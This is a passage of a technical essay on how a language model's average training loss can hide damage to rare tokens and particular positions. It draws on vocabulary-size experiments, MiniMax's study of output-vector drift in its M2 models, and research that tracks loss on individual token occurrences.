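Muon may not remove Adam's bias against rare tokens, because Muon usually trains the hidden layers while Adam still trains the output layer, where the bias arises. Kar's analysis does not cover how the two optimisers interact.

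## Can the average loss improve while rare words get worse, and does it matter?

The film-review experiment could not show what happens on new text, because its models had memorised the reviews. Better evidence comes from work on vocabulary size, which developers choose before training starts. In *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training*, Chung and Kim found that a larger vocabulary lowers the average loss on held-out text but raises the loss on rare words by two to three nats. They argue that the trade-off is worthwhile.

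### The vocabulary-size experiment

Chung and Kim built byte-pair vocabularies with 24,000, 49,000, 98,000 and 196,000 entries and trained a model with each one. They kept the text and optimiser settings the same and ran each configuration with five different seeds. The main model has 85 million parameters and a larger one has 450 million, not counting the vectors that represent the tokens. The comparison again adds up the losses on each word's pieces.

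| Model | Words | Loss with 24,000 entries (nats) | Loss with 196,000 entries (nats) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85M | All | 3.179 | 3.136 | −0.043 |
| 85M | 2,500 most frequent | 4.074 | 3.977 | −0.097 |
| 85M | 20,000 rarest | 11.183 | 13.399 | +2.216 |
| 450M | All | 2.989 | 2.888 | −0.101 |
| 450M | 20,000 rarest | 9.694 | 12.762 | +3.068 |

The typical probability that the 85M model gave a rare word where that word was correct fell from about 1 in 72,000 to 1 in 660,000. In the 450M model, it fell from 1 in 16,000 to 1 in 350,000. The figure for the 2,500 frequent words seems to weight each word equally, since an average over their occurrences would be much closer to the overall loss.

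The improvement in the average is small but consistent. It appeared at all five learning rates Chung and Kim tried, and also when input and output shared one table of token vectors. For scale, doubling the peak learning rate lowered the loss of the 85M model with the smallest vocabulary by 0.038 nats, almost as much as the eightfold increase in vocabulary did.

### Are the word losses comparable?

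Adding up the losses on a word's pieces allows all the models to be compared on the same words, but it does not remove every effect of the tokeniser. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) points out that losses per word or per byte include an initial advantage that depends on the vocabulary. Before training, the model gives every token the same probability, so the loss on each piece of a word is 10.1 nats with a vocabulary of 24,000 tokens and 12.2 nats with 196,000.

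This head start favours the small vocabulary on average loss. Schaeffer and Koyejo found that, on English web text, an untrained model has its lowest loss per byte with a vocabulary of about 24,000 entries, the smallest size Chung and Kim tested. The larger vocabularies therefore improved the average loss despite starting worse.

For rare words, whether the largest vocabulary raises or lowers the loss at the start of training depends on how the tokeniser splits them. The loss starts 5.9 nats lower for a word that goes from three pieces to two, and 4.2 nats higher for a word that stays at two. Training removes much of this difference, but Chung and Kim's figures cannot separate what remains of it from what the model failed to learn. The distinction hardly matters to a user, because the tokeniser and the model are always used together, and the combination gave rare words less probability.

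### Why a larger vocabulary hurts rare words

A vocabulary of 24,000 entries already stores nearly all common words whole, so most entries added beyond that size are rare words or long pieces of them. If a small vocabulary splits "buckwheat" into "buck" and "wheat", the model learns the vectors for those pieces from every text that contains either one. If a larger vocabulary stores "buckwheat" as one token, the model learns that token's vectors mainly from the few places where the whole word occurs.

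The model can also get worse at predicting words that are still split into pieces, because each new token makes the shorter pieces it replaces appear less often in the training data. *From Characters to Tokens* (2025), which covers models trained with vocabularies of 50,000 to 500,000 entries, notes that enlarging the vocabulary leaves many token vectors untrained or unused.

Adam's bias against rare tokens is probably not the main cause. Kar's formula gives an extra loss of only about 0.06 nats for the rarest type, assuming Chung and Kim's batch size of about 524,000 tokens and a Zipf curve with 196,000 types.

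A finding about tokenisation complicates the explanation from scarce examples. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, found that models give a string more probability when it is a single token than when it is split in two. Byte-pair encoding stops adding vocabulary entries at a planned size, so the last strings it adds and the first it leaves out are nearly alike. In a 57-million-parameter model with 32,000 entries, the strings just inside the cutoff had an average loss of 7.72 nats, against 10.60 for those just outside. The advantage was similar with 128,000 entries and shrank to about 1 nat in a model with 850 million parameters.

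The two results can both be true. Lesci and colleagues estimate what happens to one string when the rest of the vocabulary stays the same, whereas Chung and Kim added 172,000 entries at once and looked at the rarest words, many of which may still be split into several tokens. But a simple rule that rare words do worse as whole-word tokens does not fit the evidence. It is also unclear how much of the damage falls on new tokens and how much on words that stayed split.

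### Why common words improve

Chung and Kim explain the gain on common words by arguing that a larger vocabulary makes the text simpler. They measure simplicity by how small a program could compress the text using only the frequency of each token. For 45.7 billion bytes of web text, this size fell from 10.74 billion bytes with the smallest vocabulary to 10.16 billion with the largest. Most of the drop came before the vocabulary reached 98,000 entries.

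To test whether the model needs the imbalance between common and rare tokens, Chung and Kim forced all token vectors to the same length. Models normally give frequent tokens longer output vectors, which raises their scores. With equal lengths, the loss on common words and the overall loss both rose, and benchmark accuracy fell. Chung and Kim conclude that treating rare and common tokens alike harms the model. But the constraint also restricts every vector, so it could raise the loss for reasons unrelated to frequency.

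SuperBPE, a variant of byte-pair encoding, gives a reason to doubt that imbalance itself helps. Once its vocabulary reaches a set size, it also joins neighbouring words into single tokens. With 200,000 entries, its token frequencies are less uneven than those of ordinary byte-pair encoding, yet its best version had a reported average benchmark score of 43.8, against 39.8 for ordinary byte-pair encoding. Chung and Kim wrote in an early abstract that "sharper frequency imbalance helps", but the final version of their paper credits the lower complexity of the text, which fits the SuperBPE result better.

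### The case for accepting the trade

Chung and Kim argue that common words are the ones that matter for performance. The 2,500 most frequent words of the training text make up 76% to 78% of ARC, HellaSwag and SciQ, which are multiple-choice tests on science and everyday situations. They make up about 72% of both PIQA, a test of physical common sense, and a sample of general web text. With the largest vocabulary, average accuracy on the four benchmarks rose from about 54.5% to 57%.

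This is a real gain, and developers who care about such tasks have good reason to take it, but the extra vocabulary entries add many parameters. The vectors for 24,000 tokens bring the 85M model to 122 million parameters in total, and by the same arithmetic those for 196,000 would bring it to nearly 390 million. In a control experiment, Chung and Kim made the network narrower so that a model with 49,000 entries had about the same total size as the one with 24,000. Its loss was 3.563 nats instead of 3.179, and its accuracy was 50.7% instead of 54.7%. The extra entries helped only when the network kept its original width.

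Other studies find that larger vocabularies help less consistently. *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (Lopardo, Salim and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 models of about a billion parameters that differ only in their tokenisers. Models with larger vocabularies tended to have higher benchmark averages, but the correlation was statistically significant in only one of the five languages tested, Italian. In English it was 0.65, just short of significance. Three models with vocabularies of about 256,000 entries were spread across the ranking. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025), a report on building an Arabic model, also found that larger vocabularies encoded text more efficiently without necessarily improving task results.

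### What multiple-choice benchmarks miss

The coverage figures show that benchmarks resemble web text. Rare words make up a small share of both, so a benchmark score, like the average loss, can hide damage to them.

Word counts also don't show which words decide the answer. One ARC question asks which safety equipment keeps mold spores out of the respiratory system. Most of its words are common, but answering it requires understanding "spores" or "respiratory". But the question tests whether a model understands those words when it reads them, while the loss on a rare word measures how well the model predicts it.

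Prediction matters even less in multiple-choice scoring, because the model only has to give the correct option a higher probability than the others. A change that makes all four options less probable by the same factor doesn't change the score. Schaeffer and Koyejo split the loss on a correct answer into two parts. The first depends on the total probability the model gives to the listed options, and the second on the correct option's share of that total. (A third part, for the exact wording, is zero when each option has only one wording.) They did this for 49 released models on four benchmarks, scoring both the option letters and the full answers. In every case, most of the difference in loss between tokenisers was in the first part, which doesn't affect accuracy.

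The same analysis also weakens Chung and Kim's argument, because a lower average loss from a better tokeniser may not improve accuracy. Schaeffer and Koyejo compared models with the same layers and training documents but 85 different tokenisers. Loss correlated most strongly with score on school mathematics problems, at −0.30, and did not correlate with score on a grammar test. Noise in the scores would weaken any correlation, but the grammar test was the least noisy of the four tests. Chung and Kim's accuracy gain is therefore better evidence for larger vocabularies than the lower loss is.

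### A test built from rare words

*LongTail-Swap* (Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built from the rare words in a model's own training text. A large language model writes two sentences, such as "The cat is sleeping on the mat" and "The boat is sailing on the sea". Swapping "cat" and "boat" makes both sentences wrong, and the tested model should give the correct versions higher probability. Two other tasks test word forms and grammatical agreement in the same way.

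The researchers tested 16 small models trained on 10 or 100 million words. On the word-meaning task, accuracy was about 30 percentage points lower for words seen once in training than for words seen more than 512 times. The models also differed more on rare words. With 100 million words of training, the gap between the best and worst model was 3.8 times as wide on the rarest words as on the most frequent ones. A test of common words would therefore understate how much a design choice matters.

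In an appendix, Algayres and colleagues trained 125-million-parameter models that differ in their tokenisers. They compared LongTail-Swap with BLiMP, a standard grammar test that relies mostly on common words. These are the accuracies after training on the 100-million-word text:

| Tokens | Vocabulary | BLiMP (%) | LongTail-Swap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single characters | Smallest | 72.1 | 85.7 |
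| Byte-pair encoding | 16,000 | 74.1 | 84.3 |
| Byte-pair encoding | 50,000 | 75.2 | 83.5 |
| Whole words | 131,059 | 73.8 | 79.6 |

Rare-word scores fall steadily as the vocabulary grows, while BLiMP scores show no clear trend. This supports the suspicion that ordinary benchmarks can miss the harm done by a large vocabulary.

But the advantage of small vocabularies came from word forms and agreement. A model that sees the plural "-s" as a separate piece can apply it to a noun it has hardly met. Larger vocabularies usually did better on word meaning, probably because a model can more easily attach a meaning to one token than to a string of letters. The main exception was words seen only once in the larger training text, on which the whole-word model did no better than chance. The models and training texts are tiny by current standards, so the result shows that the harm can affect behaviour,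 but not how large the harm is in a modern model.

### Translation

Chung and Kim name machine translation as one task where a better average loss doesn't make up for worse predictions of rare words. Earlier research found that translation gets worse as token frequencies become more uneven. A translation system has to produce the right word itself, without a list of options. Chung and Kim suggest that a few mistranslated rare words can sharply lower BLEU, the usual translation score, which counts short word sequences shared with a human translation.

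This explanation is incomplete, because BLEU does not give rare words extra weight. A shortage of data may matter more. In earlier work that Schaeffer and Koyejo review, BLEU was highest with vocabularies of 8,000 entries or fewer on every data set except the largest, as one would expect if rare tokens had too few examples. They also cite a study in which tokenisers with a more even distribution of tokens led to worse translations, so evenness alone does not guarantee quality. The translation results still show that the best vocabulary for average loss can be the wrong one for a task.

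### Names, technical terms and rare facts

The potential harm is greatest for knowledge that few documents contain. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) notes that most knowledge appears infrequently in training text and that current evaluations obscure failures on it. Algayres and colleagues cite earlier work in which models did much worse on questions about rarely mentioned people and things.

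None of this shows that a larger vocabulary makes a model forget rare facts. A rare fact can consist entirely of common tokens, as with the birthdays in the Muon experiment, and a model can also use a rare word without being able to define it. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) found that after heavy quantisation, which compresses a model by storing each parameter with fewer digits, small models still wrote sentences with a rare word from the prompt but could no longer define it. Vocabulary size hardly predicted how much the definitions worsened (a correlation of 0.12), while they worsened less in models with more parameters (0.72).

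Those models differed in much more than vocabulary, and the damage came from compression after training. A direct test would ask Chung and Kim's models with vocabularies of 24,000 and 196,000 entries about the same rarely mentioned people, drugs or places. Until someone runs this test, the rise in rare-word loss is only a reason to suspect that such knowledge suffers.

### Larger models do not have to make the trade

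Chung and Kim also tested what happens when the model grows and the vocabulary stays the same, using Pythia, a family of open models trained on the same text. From 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the average loss fell from 4.32 to 2.26 nats. Common words accounted for about 48% of the total loss in the smallest model and almost 70% in the largest, so the contribution of all other words fell from about 2.2 nats to 0.7. The step from 160 million to 1 billion parameters lowered the average by 1.8 nats, which is far more than such an increase usually brings, so the comparison among the larger models is safer:

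| Model | Parameters | Common-word loss (nats) | Rare-word loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 1B | 3.01 | 4.99 |
| Pythia | 6.9B | 2.55 | 4.93 |
| OLMo 2 | 1B | 2.60 | 4.27 |
| OLMo 2 | 7B | 2.20 | 4.19 |

The loss improved slightly on rare words and much more on common words. The rare words here are the last 10,000 of about 333,000 words on a list of web word counts, so their losses can't be compared with those in the vocabulary experiment.

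Research on reading times suggests that larger models improve more on rare words than Chung and Kim measured. Psychologists use a model's loss on a word to predict how long people will look at it, and large models do this worse than small ones. *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size* (2024) attributes this to rare words, which larger models predict more accurately because they make better use of the earlier text. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) notes that the effect is strongest for nouns and adjectives. In *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty* (2026), the link between a word's loss and its frequency also weakened as models grew. Chung and Kim may have found smaller gains because of their word list, since the end of a raw web list probably contains many misspellings that context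 can't help predict.

More training text also helps. Algayres and colleagues found that models trained on 100 million words handled the rarest words better than models of the same size trained on 10 million, even when those words had occurred equally often in both training sets.

But a larger model only partly offsets the effect of a larger vocabulary. In the vocabulary experiment, the 450M model's rare-word loss was 1.49 nats below the 85M model's with the smallest vocabulary, but only 0.64 below it with the largest. Developers have tended to increase both model size and vocabulary size over time, with vocabularies growing from about 50,000 entries in GPT-2 to 128,000 in Llama 3 and 262,000 in Gemma 3. In the experiment, going from the 85M model with 24,000 entries to the 450M model with 196,000 lowered the average loss by 0.29 nats but raised the loss on the rarest words by 1.58.

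## What does rare-token damage look like in a released model?

Users of the M2 series of language models, made by the Chinese company MiniMax, found that the models could answer questions about the singer Ma Jiaqi but could not write his name. MiniMax traced the failure to a token that appeared very rarely in the fine-tuning data. The company posted its findings on WeChat on 9 May 2026, according to Taibo's *MiniMax responds with a lengthy article* (2026), and the MiniMax *Research* page dates the English version to 26 May.

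M2 is far larger than the models in most of the experiments above. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports 229.9 billion parameters, a vocabulary of 200,064 token types and 29.2 trillion tokens of pretraining text.

### Ruling out the tokeniser

The tokeniser splits the name 马嘉祺 into two tokens, the surname 马 (Ma) and the given name 嘉祺 (Jiaqi). The two characters of the given name share a token although they seldom appear together in everyday text. MiniMax first suspected that pretraining had used a different tokeniser, one that split the given name in two. In that case, the model would never have learned the merged token and would give it a very low probability.

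A low probability can keep a token out of the output altogether. Top-p sampling with a limit of 0.95 keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to 95% and discards the rest, which can include any token with a probability below 5% (a loss above 3 nats).

Three checks on the pretrained base model ruled out the mismatch. The input vector of 嘉祺 had an ordinary length, whereas untrained tokens tend to have abnormally short ones. Its nearest neighbours were mostly the names of other Chinese celebrities. After two example questions about other bands, the base model correctly named Ma Jiaqi as the leader of the group Teens in Times, while the fine-tuned model failed on the same prompt. This last result is the most convincing because it shows that the base model could write the name and lost this ability during later training.

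MiniMax then searched its fine-tuning data and found fewer than five samples that contained the token.

### The output vector moved and the input vector did not

MiniMax compared the model before and after fine-tuning and found that the input vectors had hardly changed. However, the output vector of 嘉祺 had changed more than almost any other in the vocabulary. In the base model, its nearest neighbours were mainly Chinese names. After fine-tuning, some names remained, but many of its neighbours were now tool-call markers and meaningless character strings.

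This explains why the model could still read the name. When 嘉祺 appears in a prompt, the model uses the input vector, which still held the information from pretraining. To write the name, the model must give 嘉祺 a high score, which depends on the output vector. One vector could change without the other because M2 stores them in separate tables, as its configuration file on Hugging Face shows. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* lists the same design for the later M2.5.

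An absent token's input vector gets no gradient, but its output vector gets a tiny one at every prediction, which lowers the token's score. *A Deafening Silence* (Han, Song and Park, 2026) explains how Adam can turn these tiny gradients into large movements. As long as the gradients keep pointing the same way, Adam's rescaling compensates for their small size, and each parameter moves by nearly the full learning rate at every step. At a learning rate of 0.00001, for example, 1,000 such steps would move each of the 3,072 entries in an M2 output vector by 0.01 and the whole vector by a distance of 0.55. The largest movement MiniMax reports is 0.87. Its investigation does not name the optimiser or the learning rate, so the comparison shows only that the explanation gives the right order of magnitude.

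### Tests of the mechanism in other models

Han and colleagues tested the mechanism by continuing to train existing models on 40 million tokens of Korean text. They measured forgetting as the rise in loss on held-out English text and code. In one set of runs, they froze the parts of the output vectors that received the smallest gradients. This removed 31% to 51% of the forgetting in five models, and the models learned Korean just as well. Freezing the corresponding parts of the input vectors made almost no difference.

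A milder intervention also reduced the forgetting. Adam adds a tiny constant, usually 0.00000001, to its divisor to avoid dividing by zero. Raising this constant to 0.0001 for the output layer alone shrinks the updates that come from very small gradients. This change removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in seven models with up to 12 billion parameters, although the benefit varied widely between seeds in one of them. Turning off weight decay changed little in the two models tested, so weight decay is not what moves the vectors here.

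The output layer contributes less to forgetting when the new data resemble the old. On Alpaca, a set of English instructions, the same intervention removed 6% to 15% of the forgetting in three models, compared with 30% to 43% on a Korean counterpart. Two of the three models were trained with different learning rates on the two sets, which may explain some of the gap.

Fine-tuning can also hide knowledge without damaging the output vectors. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a Transformer on facts about invented people, then fine-tuned it on new facts whose answers came from only part of the old range. Recall of old facts with answers outside that part collapsed, then partly recovered without further training on them. Fine-tuning had shifted the representations of all the facts in a common direction, which favoured the new answers. Subtracting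 this shift eliminated the collapse.

A similar shift could have contributed to the Ma Jiaqi failure, because a change in the context vector h can lower a token's score just as a change in its output vector can. MiniMax argues that the middle layers were probably not the main cause, since most of the model's abilities survived fine-tuning. The inference is reasonable but rests on a weak test, because the facts in the study by Palit and colleagues also survived even though the model could not retrieve them.

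If putting the old output vector of 嘉祺 back into the fine-tuned model failed to repair the token, that would be weak evidence that the vector's drift did not cause the damage. When Han and colleagues edited drifted vectors after training, they reversed less than 5% of the forgetting. They found that other changes during training had partly compensated for the drift, so undoing the drift alone left the vectors mismatched with the rest of the model.

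### How many tokens drifted?

MiniMax used cosine similarity to compare each token's output vector before and after fine-tuning. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular, and a value of 0.95 means the vector turned by about 18 degrees. In the model without the repair, 9,805 tokens (4.9% of the vocabulary) fell below 0.95, and 4,234 of those fell below 0.90. The lowest value was 0.33, a turn of about 71 degrees.

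| Language or script | Tokens | Mean similarity | Tokens below 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 8,787 | 0.950 | 2,607 (29.7%) |
| Arabic | 6,082 | 0.982 | 265 (4.4%) |
| Chinese | 38,900 | 0.986 | 1,498 (3.9%) |
| Russian | 3,928 | 0.987 | 147 (3.7%) |
| English and other Latin script | 133,798 | 0.986 | 4,731 (3.5%) |
| Korean | 3,919 | 0.981 | 131 (3.3%) |

Japanese tokens were by far the most likely to drift, but nearly half of the drifted tokens were in Latin script because that group is so large.

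Many of the tokens that moved furthest are not obscure. More than 40% were Japanese expressions from blogs and informal writing, including かもしれません, an everyday way to say "might". Others were LaTeX commands for typesetting academic papers, names of Wikipedia templates, and Chinese spam phrases. All of these occur in web text but seldom in the conversations used for fine-tuning. A developer who sorted tokens only by their frequency in the pretraining text could therefore classify some of the worst-affected ones as safe.

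The Japanese results suggested why M2.5 sometimes inserted words from other languages into Japanese conversations, which was another known fault. MiniMax concluded that the output vectors of Japanese tokens had drifted close to those of tokens from other languages, so the model confused them.

### The copying exercises

To repair the model, MiniMax repeated the fine-tuning with about 500 extra conversations. It divided the vocabulary at random into lists of about 8,000 tokens and shuffled each list. In each conversation, the user gave a list and asked the model to repeat it, and the correct reply was an exact copy. About 25 lists cover the vocabulary once, so across 500 conversations every token appears in the correct replies at least 20 times. These replies total roughly four million tokens.

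With these exercises, no token's similarity to the base model fell below 0.97. MiniMax also generated 100 replies to each of three prompts and counted those that contained characters from the wrong language:

| Prompt | Wrong language | Without exercises | With exercises |
|---|---|---|---|
| When do people in Japan give New Year's money? (in Japanese) | Russian | 47% | 1% |
| What is the shrine at the top of Mount Fuji called? (in Japanese) | Russian | 5% | 1% |
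| Write a short story (in Korean) | Chinese | 49% | 38% |

The drop from 47% to 1% is far too large to be chance, but it comes from a single prompt. With 100 replies per model, the differences between 5% and 1% and between 49% and 38% could easily be chance. The Korean result is also uncertain because MiniMax's table gives a baseline of 49%, while its text gives 30%. If the baseline was 30%, mixing rose to 38%. MiniMax describes the Korean rate as on par with the baseline and suspects that training samples that mix Chinese and Korean are the main cause.

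In a separate set of prompts for particular words, the repaired model passed 13 of 16 cases and the unrepaired model passed 4. The repaired model correctly named Ma Jiaqi as the leader of Teens in Times. The unrepaired model could not, although it introduced him correctly when the prompt contained his name. Having the word in the prompt did not always help. When asked to repeat the Chinese word for "land tax" three times, the unrepaired model wrote a different word with the same first character. It also replaced きちんと ("properly") with the near-synonym ちゃんと, and mixed Korean and Russian into its Japanese answer about inheritance tax.

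These cases exaggerate the typical benefit, because MiniMax chose many of them from known failures or from the tokens that had drifted furthest. The investigation describes ten cases, and the repaired model passed all of them while the other model passed one. If those ten are among the 16, each model passed three of the remaining six. MiniMax also had no comparison group of rare tokens whose vectors had stayed in place, so the results don't show how closely drift is related to failure.

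The repair is still good evidence that missing vocabulary caused the fault, because the two models differed only in the added exercises. It is weaker evidence that output-vector drift was the mechanism, since the exercises could have changed any part of the network. MiniMax reports no general benchmark scores for the repaired model, so it is unclear whether the repair harmed its other abilities.

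### Why the fine-tuning loss could not show the damage

MiniMax published no loss curves, so we can only infer from the arithmetic what its developers could have seen during fine-tuning. Neither the average loss nor the token-balanced loss on a text can reveal damage to a token type that never occurs in that text, because equal weighting helps only the types that are present.

Fine-tuning even slightly favors the damage, because moving probability from tokens absent from the fine-tuning text to tokens that occur in it lowers the loss. If a model moves 0.1% of its probability from absent tokens to the others, in proportion to the probabilities they already have, the loss falls by about 0.001 nats per prediction.

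The token 嘉祺 appeared in fewer than five fine-tuning samples, too few to make much difference. If a developer holds out a random 1% of the fine-tuning data, there is at least a 95% chance that it contains none of those samples. Some tokens are missing even from pretraining data. *Reversible Foundations* (2026) reports that many types in a 131,072-entry vocabulary never occurred in the training text.

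Only a reference text that contains the affected tokens can show the rise in loss. In one set of runs by Han and colleagues with a half-billion-parameter model, the loss on new Korean text fell by 0.32 nats while the loss on English and code rose by 0.14. A developer who tracked only the Korean loss would have seen steady improvement.

Even on a suitable reference text, a single overall token-balanced loss may be too coarse to reveal some damage. Suppose the loss on each of M2's 9,805 drifted tokens rose by 3 nats and nothing else changed. On a text that contains the whole vocabulary, the token-balanced loss would rise by 0.15 nats, and a balanced loss over Japanese tokens alone would rise by 0.89 nats. But if only the loss on 嘉祺 rose by 3 nats, the overall balanced loss would rise by 0.000015 nats, and a developer would need to measure that token's loss separately to notice the damage.

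A higher loss on the reference text is not always a fault either. A chat model rarely needs to predict Wikipedia template names as well as its base model did, and MiniMax considers the drift of such tokens reasonable. The reference text must therefore include rare tokens where users would want the model to write them, such as a singer's name in the answer to a question.

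## What else does the average hide besides token frequency?

Frequency bands group occurrences by token type, so damage that depends on a token's position or the kind of text around it can be spread thinly across all the bands. The formula that splits a change in average loss into group shares and group changes works for any grouping, so a developer can also group occurrences by their history during training, by position, by source or by language.

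### Single occurrences

The finest possible split tracks the loss on each token occurrence in a held-out text separately. Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) did this in *RHO-1* while continuing to pretrain TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on 15 billion tokens of mathematical web pages. They saved a checkpoint after every billion tokens and recorded its loss on about 320,000 occurrences. They then fitted a straight line to each occurrence's losses and took the difference between the line's two ends as the change in loss.

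| Group | Change along the fitted line | Final loss | Share of occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | Down by more than 0.2 nats | Any | 26% |
| Staying low | At most 0.2 nats either way | At or below average | 51% |
| Staying high | At most 0.2 nats either way | Above average | 11% |
| Rising | Up by more than 0.2 nats | Any | 12% |

The loss therefore rose at roughly 38,000 occurrences while the overall loss fell smoothly.

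Some of that 12% is probably noise. If an occurrence's loss has no trend but fluctuates between checkpoints with a standard deviation of 0.25 nats, it has about a 16% chance of being counted as rising and the same chance of being counted as falling. Lin and colleagues found that many of the strongly fluctuating occurrences came from messy text, such as gibberish, timetables and bibliographies. Others were conjunctions, word endings and punctuation marks in ordinary prose. These token types are very common, so a frequency band would average the fluctuating occurrences with thousands of stable ones of the same types.

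A rising loss is not always a fault either, because a model can get worse at many predictions while improving at the task its developers care about. Lin and colleagues also trained a version of TinyLlama on only 60% of the tokens, chosen with the help of a second model trained on curated mathematical text. Loss on the unselected tokens rose significantly, yet average accuracy on nine mathematical tests was 38.1%, compared with 21.6% after ordinary training on the same web pages. The curated text gave the new model an indirect advantage, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of dropping tokens.

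Some occurrences also get worse during ordinary pretraining. In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) studied checkpoints of OPT, Meta's family of models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. They fitted a line to each occurrence's perplexity across checkpoints and called the occurrence worsening or improving if the slope differed from zero at the 5% significance level. Other occurrences counted as stagnating if their first and last values were within 5% of their average. Only about 60% of occurrences fell into one of these three categories, and the rest fluctuated too much. As training continued, more occurrences stagnated and fewer improved or worsened.

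Chance cannot explain the whole worsening group, because random fluctuations in one model would not recur in others. Xia and colleagues picked out the token occurrences that worsened in the 1.3-billion-parameter model after the first tenth of training and followed them in larger models. Their perplexity also rose in those models, but later fell.

The stagnating occurrences were mostly prepositions, determiners and punctuation marks, which a frequency split would roughly pick out. The researchers also checked the token types, parts of speech and text positions of the worsening occurrences and found no obvious pattern, so there is no reason to expect that a plot of frequency bands would have separated them.

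### A smooth curve made of separate drops

The overall curve also gives a misleading picture of how a model learns. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens of Chinese and English text, mathematics and code. The loss at a single occurrence typically stayed on a high plateau, dropped within a short part of the training run, and then stayed on a lower plateau. They described each occurrence with an S-shaped curve:

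loss at step t ≈ final level + drop × [1 − σ(λ(t − τ))]

Here σ(z) is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which rises from 0 to 1. The learning time τ is the step at the middle of the drop, and λ sets how sudden the drop is.

When the researchers aligned the curves at the middle of each drop, the drops had nearly the same shape. The occurrences differed mainly in their learning times. Many were learned early in training and progressively fewer later, roughly following a power law. Adding up copies of one average drop, placed at the measured learning times, reproduced the slope of the overall loss curve.

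If the loss on one token occurrence in a million drops by 3 nats, the average loss falls by 0.000003 nats. A great many such drops happen at any stage of training, and together they look like steady progress. If the loss jumped on a few hundred occurrences, the increase would not be visible in the average.

In example trajectories from three runs with different random seeds, the loss on the same occurrence dropped at about the same point each time. The reconstruction also worked when Wang and colleagues varied the amount of training text or the size of the model, in more than 110 runs in total. They have published the raw losses of a million occurrences, so others can check the fits. The main limitation is that the fitted curve allows only one main change per occurrence, up or down, so it cannot represent a token that a model learns, loses and learns again. Xia and colleagues found this pattern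 in some of their worsening occurrences.

Learning time varied with other properties of the text as well as token frequency. The model learned rare types later on average, as the experiments on optimisers would suggest. But it also learned books, papers and general web text before mathematics, and code last. It learned Chinese tokens slightly later than English ones, and occurrences that it could predict well only from a long stretch of earlier text later than those that needed only a few words. The model can therefore learn to predict a common token in a novel before it can predict the same token in a program, and a frequency band would combine the two.

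### Position in the text

Later tokens in a text are usually easier to predict because the model has more context. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) measured how much lower the loss was at the 500th token than at the 50th. Between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, this gap jumped from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats in models with more than one layer. This large change in how the models used context appeared only as a small bump on the overall loss curve.

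During the same period, the models formed induction heads, parts of the attention mechanism that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever came after it. This helps with repeated phrases but can hurt when a repeated word is followed by something new. In the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, "Mrs" is followed by "Dursley" twice before it is followed by "Potter". Once the induction heads had formed, the model predicted "Dursley" again, so its loss on "Potter" rose. Its loss on the last piece of "Dursleys", which appears several times in the passage, fell sharply. Both effects depend on the preceding text and can occur even when the tokens aren't rare.

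The difference in loss between the two positions also hides some changes, because equal changes at both positions cancel. It stayed at about 0.4 nats for the rest of training, although the models kept improving. A developer would also need the loss at each position.

A related failure lasted for thousands of training steps in Pythia 160M, a small open model. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) tested the model on sentences like "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a bag to", where it should prefer "Anna". A model that favours the repeated name will choose "Tom". Accuracy dropped below the 50% expected from guessing and later recovered. Over the same period, the loss on a fixed sample of text fell from 3.734 nats at step 1,000 to 2.801 at step 5,000 and 2.677 at step 10,000, so a developer watching only the loss would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

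The average hides changes in loss at early positions because there are so few of them. In a text of 2,048 tokens, the first 64 positions make up 3% of the predictions, so a rise of 0.3 nats there adds 0.01 nats to the average. To keep such changes visible, *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) sorts positions into bins that double in width: 1–2, 3–4, 5–8 and so on. The last bin, from 1,025 to 2,048, holds half of all positions.

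Some researchers plot perplexity against the length of the text instead, but this can make a model look better at using distant context than it is. *Forgetting Transformer* (2025) points out that the plot shows a running average, which can keep falling after the loss at individual positions has levelled off. Suppose the loss is 4 nats at each of the first 1,000 positions and 3 nats at every later one. The running average is 3.5 nats after 2,000 tokens, 3.25 after 4,000 and 3.125 after 8,000, although the model gains nothing from having more than 1,000 tokens of context.

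How an evaluation program splits long documents also affects the average. In an example from *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024), a model with a 2,048-token context window must process a 4,500-token document in three pieces. The first tokens of each piece are hard to predict because the model has almost no context for them. A model with a longer context window needs fewer pieces and gets a lower perplexity partly for that reason. Overlapping the pieces reduces the distortion but takes more computation.

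Damage at distant positions can be large without affecting a test on short texts. *Training-Inference Consistent Segmented Execution for Long-Context LLMs* (2026) studies models that process long texts one segment at a time. It compares a version that used the same procedure in training and in later use with a version that did not. On texts of 4,000 tokens, the mismatched version had a slightly better perplexity, 7.16 against 7.18. On texts of 64,000 tokens, its perplexity was 111.38 against 7.07, a difference of about 2.8 nats in average loss.

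The average can also hide damage at some positions in a text when improvements at other positions offset it. *A Controlled Study on Long Context Extension and Generalization in LLMs* (2024) compared methods for lengthening the context window of LLaMA 2. These methods lowered the loss at distant positions and raised it at early ones, so whether the average improves depends on the length of the test documents.

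### Tokens that depend on distant text

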